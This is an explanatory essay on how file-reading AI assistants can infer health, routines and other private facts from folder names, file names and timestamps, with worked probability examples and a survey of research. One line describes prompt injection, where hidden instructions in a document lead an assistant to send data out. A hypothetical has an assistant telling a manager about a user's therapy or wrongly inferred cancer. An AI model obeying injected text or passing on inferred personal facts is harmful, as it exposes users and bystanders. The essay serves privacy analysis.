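# What AI assistants can infer about people from their files and folders

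## What a file-reading assistant sees, and what counts as inference

A file-reading assistant is an AI system that can list, open and often change files on a person's computer or cloud drive. It combines a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, with ordinary software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both made mainly for programmers, have this design. Claude Cowork, also from Anthropic, does more general office work. Anthropic promises in *Claude Cowork* that the user chooses which folders and tools the assistant may use.

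These assistants find documents, sort folders and fill in forms. To do so they have to look through files, and a collection of files can support conclusions that its owner never wrote down: that someone is in treatment, say, or looks after a parent, or works at night. Privacy researchers call the drawing of such conclusions inference. (Engineers use the same word for running a model to get a response, which is a separate matter.)

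### One request, from listing to answer

Suppose someone types "find my last tax return". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineering account from OpenAI, sets out the cycle that follows. Applied to this request, it runs roughly like this:

1. The software on the computer puts together a prompt, the text that goes to the model. It holds standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Codex also adds the path of the current folder. In Bolin's example the path is `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, so an account name and two folder names go out before the model has looked for anything.
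2. The model has no view of the disk. It replies with a tool call, a request that the software run a command such as `ls`, which lists a folder.
3. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The output is a directory listing: the names of the files and folders in one location, often with sizes and dates.
4. The model picks a likely folder, requests a listing of that one too, and then requests the text of one or more files. Each result enters the prompt in the same way.
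5. Once the model stops requesting tools, it writes its answer, here perhaps a file path and a tax year.

When the model runs on the user's own machine, all of this can stay there. When it runs on a provider's servers, names leave the computer at step 3, the text of files leaves at step 4, and dates leave as soon as any listing includes them. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code runs locally but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. The local part is the software that executes the commands. With Cowork, Anthropic runs that part too on its own servers, in a temporary environment, and notes that this isolation does not change what the assistant can read through the access a user has granted.

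Companies also collect usage statistics, and it is easy to mistake a promise about those for a promise about the model's input. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, written for a research application, the usage statistics include no file names or file contents, but requests to the model include the whole conversation so far. That covers the contents of files the model has read, any remembered facts about the user, and the output of commands, which would include any directory listing a command produced.

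Here is an invented listing of the kind that might come back at step 3, with the date on which each folder last changed:

```
2026-11-30   Care home - Mum
2026-11-24   Clinic invoices
2026-11-19   Job applications
2026-10-02   Flat - Leeds
2026-02-03   Taxes
```

Only the last line is relevant to the request. The other four appear because a listing shows everything in a folder, and they stay in the prompt during later steps. Codex resends the whole conversation with each new call, Bolin writes, and a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The listing drops out only when the conversation grows too long and the software replaces the conversation with a shorter version, which may omit the folder names.

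### Structure, timing and content

The evidence in a file collection comes in three layers, and an assistant can reach the first two without opening a file.

The outermost layer is structure and names, which covers what a person calls their files, which folders they make and what they put in each. An organisational trace is a sign of someone's life left in these choices, or in how they date and repeat files, such as a folder called "Job applications". *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes the same thing in databases, where table and column names show what an organisation records about people even if a query returns no rows. Folder names should work similarly, though no published study appears to have measured how much a language model can infer from folder structure alone.

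The second layer is timing, which an assistant can read from file metadata with one tool call. File metadata is what the system records about a file other than its content, including its name, path, size, owner, and the times it was created and last changed. Glama's *get_file_info* reproduces the code of a widely available tool that returns a file's size, permissions and times "without reading the actual content". The extension in Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026) includes that tool, along with separate ones for listing a folder, showing the whole folder tree and reading a file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can also see a project's recent commit history, which is a dated log of who changed what.

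When most people think about privacy, they think of the content layer, which is the text or image inside the file. The three layers overlap. For example, the filename `2026-11-24 physio invoice.pdf` reveals a date and much of the file's content.

### Read, inferred or combined

An assistant can learn a personal fact from these layers in three ways. The simplest is direct reading, as when the assistant opens a letter that states a diagnosis.

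Attribute inference means concluding a personal fact, such as a job, an illness or a home town, from data that does not state it. The name "Clinic invoices" does not identify an illness, but an invoice with a specialist's letterhead may be enough to guess one. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, distinguishes this from attribute aggregation, where the model acts as a search engine and finds facts that somebody has stated somewhere. In its example, a research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Pet names matter because websites ask for them in password-recovery questions.

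The third way is combination, where several harmless records together reveal a fact that none of them contains. A parking receipt from near a hospital, a pharmacy bill and a blocked-out afternoon in a work calendar each mean little alone. If all three fall on the same day every three weeks, they suggest a course of treatment. Lahjouji and Colaco call it inference if someone can deduce an unseen attribute from one response, and compositional leakage if it takes two or more. They think step-by-step safeguards address compositional leakage least, since each step passes inspection by itself.

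Routine inference, a less settled term, means concluding from the timing of records when and how often a person does something. For example, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes how a series of timed GPS coordinates, once someone interprets it, becomes the drive from home to work. Dated files can support the same kind of inference.

Facts obtained in any of these ways can become part of a profile, which is a set of stated and inferred facts about one person that are kept or used together. Nissenbaum gives examples from marketing, where data brokers sort people under invented labels such as "Rural everlasting", for older, less educated rural people with low net worth. An assistant's profile of its user needs no label and may never exist as a document. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) argues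 that an assistant with access to many sources creates a dataset worth more than its parts. A music service may know that someone plays a list called "depressing songs", while an assistant can compare the list with that person's recent messages and infer a reason.

Privacy International leaves open whether such conclusions would be correct, and the same uncertainty applies to all inference from files. "Job applications" may belong to someone who is hiring. The clinic invoices may be for a child's care or part of a freelance bookkeeper's work. A wrong guess can still do harm if somebody acts on it.

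### Who might come to hold an inferred fact

The harm depends a good deal on who ends up with the fact. Several parties could:

- The assistant itself. Whatever it has read sits in its context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once. Some assistants also have persistent memory, notes about a user that they keep from one session to the next. Claude Code saves such notes automatically and loads up to 200 lines or 25 KB of them, whichever limit comes first, when a session starts, Anthropic explains.
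- The provider. For people on its consumer plans, Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days, or for five years if they let the company use it to improve its models. Staff may sometimes look. For Claude Science, Anthropic requires a specific reason before anyone reviews the logs, such as content that an automated safety system flagged, a security incident or a legal obligation.
- People the assistant writes to. An email, a completed form or a shared document can carry a fact further than the user meant it to go.
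- Others who share the machine. Claude Code stores its session transcripts on the computer as plain text, for 30 days by default. A family that uses one login can read them.
- An intruder, who may have stolen the laptop or planted malicious software on it. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that the assistant will read, a technique known as prompt injection, and so get the assistant to send data out.
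- An employer. On some Enterprise plans the organisation can retrieve transcripts of its members' Claude Science sessions, which Anthropic keeps for six years unless the organisation sets another period.
- The state. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that courts and authorities in many countries may be able to order the release of conversations, as they already do with email and cloud documents. Courts can also stop deletion. Mireshghallah and Li cite a US federal order of May 2025 that made OpenAI preserve consumer ChatGPT conversations even after users had deleted them.

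Most of these parties would receive a transcript. If it includes the file listing, a reader can later infer the conclusion even if the transcript doesn't state it, perhaps using a better model than the one that first processed the listing.

### When a flow of information is improper

Some of these information flows are fine, because people want an assistant to use what it finds. If privacy meant secrecy, every useful answer would count as a loss of privacy. Researchers on AI agents often turn instead to contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2004) developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to address surveillance in public places, which older theories of privacy handled badly.

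Nissenbaum states the theory in full in the 2019 article. To judge a flow, one must specify five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Nissenbaum calls these terms the "transmission principle"; examples include consent, confidentiality, purchase and a court warrant. One then compares the flow with what people in that setting have good reason to expect. As evidence, Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments, run with Kirsten Martin, in which people's expectations depended on all five.

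Suppose a user asks the assistant to claim back the cost of psychotherapy, and the assistant sends the user's health insurer an invoice from the "Clinic invoices" folder. The insurer needs to know about the therapy in order to pay, and receives the fact in confidence. A week later the user asks the assistant to tell a manager why Tuesday afternoons are no good for meetings, and the assistant writes that the user has therapy then. The subject, sender and fact are the same in both messages, but the recipient and the terms are different, because nothing obliges the manager to keep the fact within health care. By the norms of most workplaces, the assistant should have written only that the user has a standing appointment.

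Now suppose the assistant never opened the invoice and worked out the therapy from file names and dates. Nissenbaum's article rejects the view that permission to see the names covers whatever can be inferred from them. She describes this view as the prevailing logic of the data industry, in which companies apply the loose rules for low-grade data to every conclusion they draw from it. The article holds that how a new fact was derived does not determine whether it may flow. An insurer that buys step counts and body weights from a fitness company and uses them to predict heart disease cannot handle the prediction under fitness-app rules just because it
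came from fitness data.

The argument that users consent because they picked the folder and can pick another has some force for facts they know are in it. It is much weaker for facts they don't know a model can infer. Nissenbaum argues that agreeing to data collection is hardly a choice when people can't see what the data means.

The theory is hard to apply to files because it relies on norms, and people have norms about therapy, salaries and votes but none about a "last changed" time. Nissenbaum concedes the general problem for what the article calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks and bare coordinates, which no norm covers until someone interprets them. File times look like a good example, because one is trivial but a few hundred may show when a person sleeps. The theory also has a gap when information is reused for a new purpose. If an assistant reads a folder to find a tax return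 and later uses the same folder to guess what its user can afford, it has passed nothing to anyone new. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding use as a sixth item, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded".

Files can also contain information about people who never used the computer. A tax return may list a spouse and children, and a freelancer's drive holds information about clients. In Mireshghallah and Li's classification of privacy incidents, the person exposed by attribute inference is a bystander, not the model's user. The folder "Care home - Mum" is mostly about the mother's health and money. Her son or daughter can give an assistant access to it with one click, but she sees no permission prompt and has no account from which to delete the transcript.

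## How names, folders and dates add up to a routine

Suppose an assistant looking for one document lists everything in a person's main folder. In the invented listing below, each line gives the date and time a file last changed, then its path, which consists of the folders leading to the file and the file's name.

```
2026-09-02 20:15   Family/School rota autumn.xlsx
2026-10-14 21:38   Health/Oncology/scan_001.pdf
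2026-10-29 22:05   Health/Oncology/scan_002.pdf
2026-11-11 21:52   Health/Oncology/scan_003.pdf
2026-09-01 10:56   Health/Physio/2026-09-01.m4a
2026-09-08 10:54   Health/Physio/2026-09-08.m4a
2026-09-15 10:58   Health/Physio/2026-09-15.m4a
2026-09-24 11:03   Health/Physio/2026-09-24.m4a
2026-09-29 10:55   Health/Physio/2026-09-29.m4a
2026-10-06 10:57   Health/Physio/2026-10-06.m4a
2026-10-13 10:56   Health/Physio/2026-10-13.m4a
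2026-11-03 10:59   Health/Physio/2026-11-03.m4a
2026-11-10 10:54   Health/Physio/2026-11-10.m4a
2026-11-18 11:01   Health/Physio/2026-11-18.m4a
2026-11-24 10:56   Health/Physio/2026-11-24.m4a
2026-12-01 10:57   Health/Physio/2026-12-01.m4a
2026-09-30 06:00   Work/Payslips/2026-09 payslip.pdf
2026-10-30 06:00   Work/Payslips/2026-10 payslip.pdf
2026-11-30 06:00   Work/Payslips/2026-11 payslip.pdf
2026-11-29 23:47   Work/Sick pay query_final_v3.docx
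```

Without opening any of these files, an assistant could guess from their structure and timing that their owner is a parent, has a job that pays on the last working day of the month, sees a physiotherapist on Tuesday mornings, has cancer, does paperwork late in the evening and is worried about sick pay. These guesses are all plausible, but any of them could be wrong.

### Six types of clue

| Clue | In the listing | What it suggests | Innocent explanations |
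|---|---|---|---|
| Naming convention | Recordings and payslips have the date in their names, year first | A methodical owner | A recording app or payroll system chose the names, or an employer has a rule |
| Recurrence | A recording most Tuesdays, a payslip every month | A standing appointment and a steady job | The owner is the physiotherapist, or keeps a relative's payslips |
| Time of day | Scans between 21:38 and 22:05, recordings at about 11:00 | Evenings are the only free time, and the owner is away from work on Tuesday mornings | The scanner uploads on a schedule, the clock is set to another time zone, or the owner works nights |
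| Gap | No recordings between 13 October and 3 November | A holiday, an illness or a hospital stay | The physiotherapist was away, nobody pressed record, or someone moved the files |
| Nesting | "Oncology" is inside "Health", not "Work" | The illness is the owner's | The illness is a relative's, or the owner files study notes under "Health" |
| Version suffix | "final_v3" | The owner rewrote the letter several times, so it mattered | Habit, an old template, or a colleague's edits |

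Using one clue to interpret another can mislead. The recordings skip two Tuesdays, 20 and 27 October, which could suggest a hospital stay when read alongside the Oncology scan of 29 October, or a half-term holiday when read alongside the school rota. The word "scan" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a medical image or a letter that somebody scanned at home.

### How much names and folders give away

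File names can identify documents very accurately when the names are descriptive. In *Document Classification using File Names*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) trained simple programs to sort PDFs into 15 types, such as résumés, newsletters and restaurant menus, by name alone. On names that contain the type or a synonym for it, such as `john_smith_cv_2024.pdf`, one program was right 99.6% of the time on one collection and 96.6% on another. These figures exclude the names it was least sure of, which were under a tenth of the total.

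Many file names are less helpful. Li and colleagues also labelled 1,198 PDFs picked at random from the web. Of these, 548 belonged to one of the 15 types, but only 284 of those had names that indicated their type. One of the others was a job advertisement called `12042023-NMPH.pdf`. People often name public documents like these for strangers to understand, so private files may well be harder to identify.

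*The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (Harkous, Rahman and colleagues, 2016) compared the interests that text-analysis software inferred from 200 Google Drive users' file names with those it inferred from the files' contents. Of the broad topics drawn from the names, such as finance, 78% were also among the user's top five topics by content. The match was 61% for narrower topics, such as venture capital, and 31% for more detailed tags, called concepts. Because both sets of results came from the same software, the comparison can't show that the users really had these interests, and some matches on labels as broad as "finance" would happen by chance. The test also covered only interests, not schedules.

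Folder names are more personal than file names and harder for an outsider to interpret. Henderson (2005), in *Genre, Task, Topic and Time*, classified the folder names of six university employees. Most names gave the kind of document inside, a task, a subject or a period. Others named a person, a source ("From Brenda") or a level of secrecy ("Confidential", "Private"), and a snooper could use names of that last type to decide where to look first. Even after interviewing all six people at length, Henderson could not interpret 18% of a person's folder names on average, and 36% for one person. A language model without those interviews would presumably do worse on such names, though six people from one university are too few to show how much worse.

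Nesting makes up for some of this. In Henderson's example, a lecturer puts a file into `Courses/2005/INFOSYS 222/Lectures`, which attaches four facts to the file, whatever its own name is. In the invented listing, `scan_001.pdf` means almost nothing without the two folder names in front of it. Paths can be very informative when the question is narrow. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for police that detects such material from file paths alone, with 97% accuracy in tests.

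The order in which folders are nested is a weaker clue. The three course managers in Henderson's slides, *Personal Digital Document Management*, had the same job, but one sorted first by time, one by type of document and one by task. Given such differences, it would be rash to infer from an "Oncology" folder inside "Health" that the owner is the one who is ill.

Tidy file names are a weak clue to a person's character. The University of Bath's *File Naming* (2026) recommends writing full dates as YYYYMMDD or YYMMDD and giving numbers at least two digits. Someone whose files all follow that pattern may be methodical, or may be following an employer's rules.

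### Ten Tuesdays out of twelve

Dates support firmer conclusions because one can calculate how often a pattern would arise by chance. Ten of the twelve recordings in the listing fall on a Tuesday, and the other two on Thursday 24 September and Wednesday 18 November.

Suppose there were no rhythm at all, so that each recording was equally likely to fall on any day of the week, whatever the others did. Twelve recordings can then fall on weekdays in 7¹² ways, all equally likely. To get exactly ten Tuesdays, there are 66 ways to choose which ten recordings they are and 6 × 6 = 36 ways to place the other two. Eleven Tuesdays can happen in 12 × 6 = 72 ways and twelve in one. The chance of ten or more is therefore:

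```
(66 × 36 + 72 + 1) / 7^12  =  2,449 / 13,841,287,201  ≈  0.00000018
```

The chance of ten or more falling on a Tuesday is about 1.8 in 10 million. But nobody predicted Tuesday in advance, and ten Wednesdays would have looked just as striking. The fairer figure is the chance of ten or more falling on the same day of the week, whichever day that is. This is seven times larger, or about 1.2 in a million.

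Few physiotherapists see patients at weekends, so the starting assumption of seven possible days is also too high. With five, the chance of coincidence rises to about 1 in 44,000, which is still small enough to rule it out for practical purposes.

Short series are much weaker evidence of a routine. Three files fall on the same weekday by chance once in 49 times. A computer with 500 folders of three files each would have about ten such folders even if its owner had no routine, and an assistant that searched every folder for patterns would find them all.

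The routine is visible only because each session left a new file. Beran, Hrdina and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory Analysis of File System Metadata for Rapid Investigation of Security Incidents*, point out that updating a timestamp overwrites the old one. An exercise diary edited every Tuesday for a year would show only the date of the last edit, and copying or syncing can distort even that. This owner preserves the date of each session by putting it in the file name.

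The calculation shows that something happens on Tuesdays. The figure of 1.2 in a million is the chance of such a lopsided count if there were no weekly rhythm, not the chance that the owner does not go to physiotherapy. The owner may be a patient, a parent who takes a child, a student on placement, or a physiotherapist who works at that clinic one day a week. All of these would produce the same dates, so more Tuesdays would not help to tell them apart.

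Someone who wants to know when a flat will be empty can use the pattern without knowing what causes it, and can guess that the next session ends at around 11:00 on 8 December. But the sessions might be video calls that the owner takes at home, in which case the flat wouldn't be empty.

### One folder called "Oncology"

A folder name appears only once, so there is nothing to count. Instead, we can compare how likely a fact about the person was before we saw the name with how likely it is afterwards. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) uses this comparison to define a privacy risk, which exists if a clue makes a private attribute materially more probable than it was before. In that paper the clue is that someone has opened a particular AI agent, but the definition works equally well for a folder name.

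Bayes' rule is the formula for the update. It needs three numbers, and the ones used here are invented:

- 1% of computer owners are cancer patients. This is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the computer.
- 30% of patients have a folder called "Oncology" or something similar.
- 1% of everyone else has one too.

Take 10,000 owners. Of the 100 patients, 30 have the folder. Of the 9,900 others, 99 have it. That makes 129 owners with the folder, of whom 30 are patients, so the probability after seeing the folder, called the posterior, is 30/129, or about 23%. As a formula:

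```
P(patient | folder)  =  (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01)  ≈  0.23
```

Given the folder, the person is 23 times more likely to have cancer, but guessing that they do would still be wrong about three times out of four.

The letter about sick pay raises the probability further. If 50% of patients and 5% of others have such a letter on their computers, and within each group it is no more common among people who have the folder, then 15 of the 30 patients and about 5 of the 99 others have both the folder and the letter. The posterior is now 15 out of 20, or about 75%.

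A calculation like this is very sensitive to its inputs. If 3% of other people had an Oncology folder instead of 1%, the first posterior would fall from 23% to 9%. Nobody appears to have measured the real percentages.

Today's better models can do the arithmetic. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins and gave language models the prior for each family and the exact probabilities behind every test result. Models that had to answer immediately gave probabilities far from those Bayes' rule produces. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, came very close in the simple version of the task. In a harder version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the correct method only when it could run code. An assistant reading someone's files isn't given these probabilities, so it has to guess, for example, how often healthy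 people name a folder "Oncology". If that guess is bad, its conclusion can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right.

#### Where the calculation breaks

The step from 23% to 75% assumed that the two clues were independent, meaning that within each group, having one did not make the other more likely. Clues in a file collection are often not independent, and the three scans inside the Oncology folder are an example. In the general population, scanned hospital letters might well be ten times more common among patients, and a careless calculation would multiply the odds by ten again. But nearly everyone who has an Oncology folder keeps documents in it. If all 30 patients with the folder have scans there, and so do 90 of the 99 others, the probability of being a patient rises only from 23% to 25%.

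Doctors face the same problem when they combine test results. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* warns that simply multiplying the probabilities of dependent tests leads to incorrect inferences. The remedy is to ask how likely each result is given the results already known. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* treats a check for independence as necessary before using the simpler method. Researchers can run that check for medical tests on patient records, but no comparable data exist for folder names.

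Carers are a bigger problem than scans because their files resemble those of patients. Suppose 60 of the 99 others with the folder are looking after a relative with cancer. They may need time off or write letters for the patient, so suppose half of them also have a file about sick pay, just as patients do. Then 30 carers, 15 patients and about 2 other people have both clues, which lowers the probability that the owner is a patient from 75% to 32%. The clues are still good evidence that the owner or a relative has cancer, but they don't reliably show which.

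A folder called "Oncology" is almost no evidence of cancer if its owner is a clinician. Suppose half of all cancer nurses keep a work folder with that name. Nurses who have cancer themselves might create one for work or for their own illness, so suppose 65% of them have one. Finding the folder then raises the probability that a nurse has cancer from 1% to only 1.3%. An assistant could allow for this only if it knew the owner's job.

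Files on a shared computer may suggest that someone is a patient without showing which person it is. If two adults use the laptop equally, each with a 1% prior, and the other figures stay the same, the folder and the letter together give an 86% chance that at least one of them is a patient, but only about a 43% chance for each person. An assistant that assumes the person named on the account is the only user would assign that person the full 86%.

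### What a language model adds

A program could have counted the Tuesdays in the invented listing decades ago. Investigators have long built timelines from file metadata, and a tool by Beran and colleagues shows the records as a list, a histogram and a set of clusters. Such tools can also help an analyst spot automation, because a script creates many files in a few seconds while a person takes longer. In that listing, this approach would draw attention to the payslips, which all arrive at exactly 06:00. But the analyst has to work out what a folder name like "Oncology" means, because a timeline tool doesn't interpret it.

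Other older programs did handle meaning, within limits their makers set beforehand. The classifier of Li and colleagues sorts documents into 15 types, none of which is a privacy notice. The police tool answers a single question. Such a program could connect sick pay with cancer treatment only if someone had thought of the connection and written it in.

A language model learns this sort of knowledge from its training text. It can recognise "physio" as short for physiotherapy, "rota" as a British word for a schedule, and sick pay as pay for employees who are ill. It can therefore combine a payslip, a hospital department and a late-night letter into one account, even if nobody has written a rule for combining them.

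In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built around this ability. They argue that earlier software of this kind depended on data in a fixed format. Their system accepts any input a model can process, including screenshots, notifications and changes to files. It turns these observations into plain statements about the user, each with a confidence score, then looks up related statements and revises them as new evidence arrives. For example, a wedding invitation on screen might lead it to record that the user is invited, with confidence 1.0, and needs to buy or rent a suit, with confidence 0.4.

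The confidence score is a sensible precaution because it keeps a guess from being treated as fact in later steps. Users who checked the statements found about three quarters of them accurate, but the system had read their emails and attachments. The result therefore reflects content as well as timing, and it doesn't show how well the same method would work with a file listing alone.

Microsoft researchers have done the reverse, generating files from descriptions of people. In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026) had language models invent 1,000 computers, each based on a short description of a person, to train office assistants without using anyone's private files. From a few lines about a financial adviser, the models produced a name, an employer, colleagues and working habits, then a set of drives with folders such as `ClientWork`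 and `ModelPortfolios`. The files have plausible dates and names like `CapMarketsOutlook_2026_FINAL.pdf`.

A model that can generate plausible folders from a description of a person probably has most of what it needs to infer a plausible person from folders, but that person may not be the real owner. On a synthetic computer, every file follows from the description, so the clues all agree. A real disk may also contain a flatmate's CV, folders from a previous job and forgotten downloads. A model that treats all files as part of one coherent picture of the owner will tend to include these too.

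### Why a wrong guess can do harm

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, found that false inferences about people can bother them, as true ones can. They showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences, selected from those a model had drawn from the users' own past chats. Participants rated 22 of them as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate and uncomfortable.

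An assistant reading files could easily make the same mistakes. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the system took a detail from it as a fact about the participant. It gave another participant someone else's name. In a third case it treated a single request as a lasting habit, which is the same error as inferring a routine from three dates. That participant wanted to be able to reply that the system was wrong and that the question had come up only once.

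Most reactions were mild, with an average comfort rating of about 4 out of 5. But the participants saw the inferences privately, with nothing at stake. The evidence also comes from the content of chats, not from files. It shows that false inferences cause discomfort, but it doesn't show how much damage they do once somebody acts on them.

Suppose the owner of the invented listing is a cancer nurse in good health, and an assistant has stored "user is being treated for cancer" in its persistent memory. When asked to fill in a travel insurance form, the assistant ticks the box for a serious illness, and the premium goes up. If it also mentions cancer treatment to the nurse's manager, the nurse may miss a promotion, just as if the illness were real.

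A false inference can also be harder to get rid of than a true one. People can't correct a conclusion they don't know exists, and no document in the folder contains the mistake, so there is no obvious place to look for it. Correcting it may also mean revealing private information. If the owner is caring for her father, who has cancer, and her manager believes she is the patient, the natural way to correct that belief is to disclose her father's diagnosis.

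## Studies of real file collections and of timing records

Researchers have checked some of the guesses an assistant might make from a file listing against real people and computers. They have tested personality most directly, and found that the layout of a person's folders reveals very little about it. They have studied routines much less. In one study, they looked for routines in the file times of about a thousand used drives, but did not report checking the results against the owners' lives. Better evidence about routines comes from telephone records and the logs that programmers keep of their work, which resemble file times in some ways.

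### Personality and the shape of a folder tree

In *PIM and personality* (2014), Massey, TenBrook and colleagues looked for links between people's file systems and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. (PIM is personal information management, the study of how people keep, organise and find their own information.) Their program recorded where files were and how folders nested but stripped out the names, according to *Total recall*, an article from UC Santa Cruz, where the team worked.

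More conscientious people kept fewer files and put more of them in each folder. The link with folder size held only for people with few files overall, and the results differed somewhat between Mac and Windows users. Accounts of the study differ on neuroticism. UC Santa Cruz reports that people who scored high on it had more files on their desktops, especially when their workload grew. *The ubiquitous digital file* (Dinneen and Julien, 2020), a review of more than 230 publications, reports that the study found no such link. *Does Mood Change How We Organize Digital Files?* (Massey, 2017), the lead author's dissertation, mentions a "modest relationship" with both traits. Either way, the effects were small, and Steve Whittaker, one of the team, warned against reading too much into them.

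A larger study, Dinneen and Frissen's *Mac Users Do It Differently* (2020), found even less. It analysed the file collections of 348 volunteers aged 14 to 64, which held about 50 million files in 8 million folders. Each volunteer ran a program that asked some questions and then scanned the places where they said they managed files, skipping system folders and hidden files. The researchers calculated 17 measures of each collection: three of its size, nine of the shape of the folder tree (such as its depth and breadth) and five of how the files were spread over it. They compared these with scores on a ten-item test of the Big Five and a questionnaire about sense of direction.

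A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two things do not rise and fall together. Dinneen and Frissen examined 96 correlations, each in three ways. All lay between −0.18 and 0.16, and most were close to 0. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about five that pass the usual 5% test of significance.

They also tried to predict each file measure from several scores at once. Their best models used conscientiousness, agreeableness and sense of direction, and explained less than 7.4% of the variation in measures such as the total number of files. Knowing all three scores would make the typical prediction error less than 4% smaller, because the error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation, and √(1 − 0.074) is about 0.96.

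These findings leave open how much files can reveal about personality, for two reasons. First, the test had only two items for each trait, and the noisy scores from such a short test weaken any correlation. If half the variation in the scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.18. Even 0.25, though, would be a poor basis for judging one person. Second, an assistant would work in the opposite direction, from files to personality, and could use all 17 measures together. Dinneen and Frissen did not test that, and they suggest that future work look for common profiles in the data.

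The operating system made much more difference than personality did. These are some of the averages they found:

| | Mac | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 106,000 | 45,000 | 61,000 |
| Folders | 19,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Files per folder | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Deepest level of folders | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Files left loose at the top | 3 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Empty folders | 8% | 13% | 5% |

Dinneen and Frissen could not explain these differences, which did not seem to come from hardware or from who the users were. Such differences could mislead anyone trying to infer character from a folder tree. For example, an assistant that had learned from Massey and colleagues that conscientious people put more files in each folder would conclude that Linux users are far more conscientious than Mac users.

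Mood may also affect how people organise files. In a laboratory experiment, Massey put people into a happy or a sad mood and then had them organise a set of files. The sad participants made significantly more folders. In a second study, Massey found no evidence that people's lasting emotional tendencies were related to the number or depth of folders on their own computers. So a large number of folders is not a sign that someone is generally unhappy, though they may have made some of them while in a sad mood.

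All of this evidence concerns only the shape of the folder structure. Massey and colleagues removed the names. Dinneen and Julien (2019), who studied the same 348 collections as Dinneen and Frissen, confirm in *What's in People's Digital File Collections?* that the software recorded only whether file and folder names repeated, not the names themselves. The weak results are a good reason to distrust an assistant that calls its user conscientious because the folders are tidy. But neither study looked at names or searched the dates for routines, so the results don't show what an assistant could learn from a folder called "Oncology" or from a recording made every Tuesday, like those in the invented listing.

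### What people put in names

Studies have described the kinds of names people give their files, but nobody appears to have measured how often the names of private files include dates, personal names or topics. According to the review by Dinneen and Julien, people name files after the type of document, its purpose, a project, or a date such as a deadline. Folder names mostly follow the kinds that Henderson found, though some give a priority. Some people add characters to the start of a name only to control the sort order, so the "01" in a folder called "01 Mum" may only mean that its owner wanted it at the top of the list.

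For *The File Naming Habits of Personal Computer Users*, Chapman (1999) interviewed eleven people about file names picked at random from their computers. Interviews can reveal why a person chose a name, which a file listing can't, but eleven people are too few to show how common a habit is.

File names have grown longer, so they can reveal more about people. The studies in Dinneen and Julien's review found an average length of 6 characters in 1982, 12.6 in 2003 and 18.8 in 2015. A full date with hyphens takes ten characters, too many for a typical name in 1982, but a typical name in 2015 could hold the date and a short word or two.

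Several other findings in the review suggest that a listing is harder to interpret than it looks:

- Software creates many of the folders. At one organisation, 40% of all files were in default folders, whose names reveal nothing about the person.
- A folder may represent a plan. In various studies between 8% and 18% of folders were empty, and people sometimes make a folder for a project that has not begun. An empty folder called "Divorce" could be years old and have come to nothing.
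- Outsiders struggle with other people's systems. Colleagues who share files have trouble finding things in folders that someone else arranged, and the changes that make a system clearer to its owner often make it less clear to others.

Repeated names are also common. They made up 20% to 30% of names in the studies of work collections that Dinneen and Julien cite in their 2019 paper. Some people told researchers that they download the same email attachment several times. An assistant could mistake three copies of one physiotherapy invoice for three appointments, especially if the owner downloaded them in different weeks.

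The same paper indicates how much of a collection is likely to be informative. Only 39 of the 348 participants used their computers purely for personal matters, and their collections typically held between 45,000 and 85,000 files, of which 22–29% were images and 3–5% were text documents. An assistant could list all of these roughly 2,000 documents, which is far more than most people could remember keeping.

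File types alone may hint at someone's work. Knowledge workers, such as doctors and journalists, had more text documents and far fewer folders than other groups. IT staff's collections were around ten times the size of personal ones, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These are differences between group averages, and the researchers did not test how well they predict an individual's occupation.

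### How investigators read file times

Forensic examiners, who search computers for evidence, have long worked with timing records. *Creating a standardized corpus for digital* (2025), a paper on forensic methods, describes timestamps as essential evidence that examiners use everywhere.

The basic tool is a timeline. Most file systems keep up to four times for each file: when someone or something last read its content, when the content last changed, when the file's own record last changed (for instance, its access rights), and when the file was created. An examiner extracts all of these and sorts them into one list, in which a single file can appear several times. Beran and colleagues put the usual length at hundreds of thousands of entries. Here is an invented example with one file:

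```
2024-03-02 14:10   content changed   letter.docx
2026-11-21 09:32   created           letter.docx
2026-11-21 09:32   record changed    letter.docx
```

The letter's last-change time is more than two years earlier than its creation time. Beran and colleagues explain that this usually happens because copying a file from another computer tends to preserve the time of the last change but gives the copy a new creation time. An examiner would conclude that someone finished the letter in March 2024 and that it arrived on this computer on 21 November 2026. An assistant that looked only at creation times would infer that its user had just written the letter.

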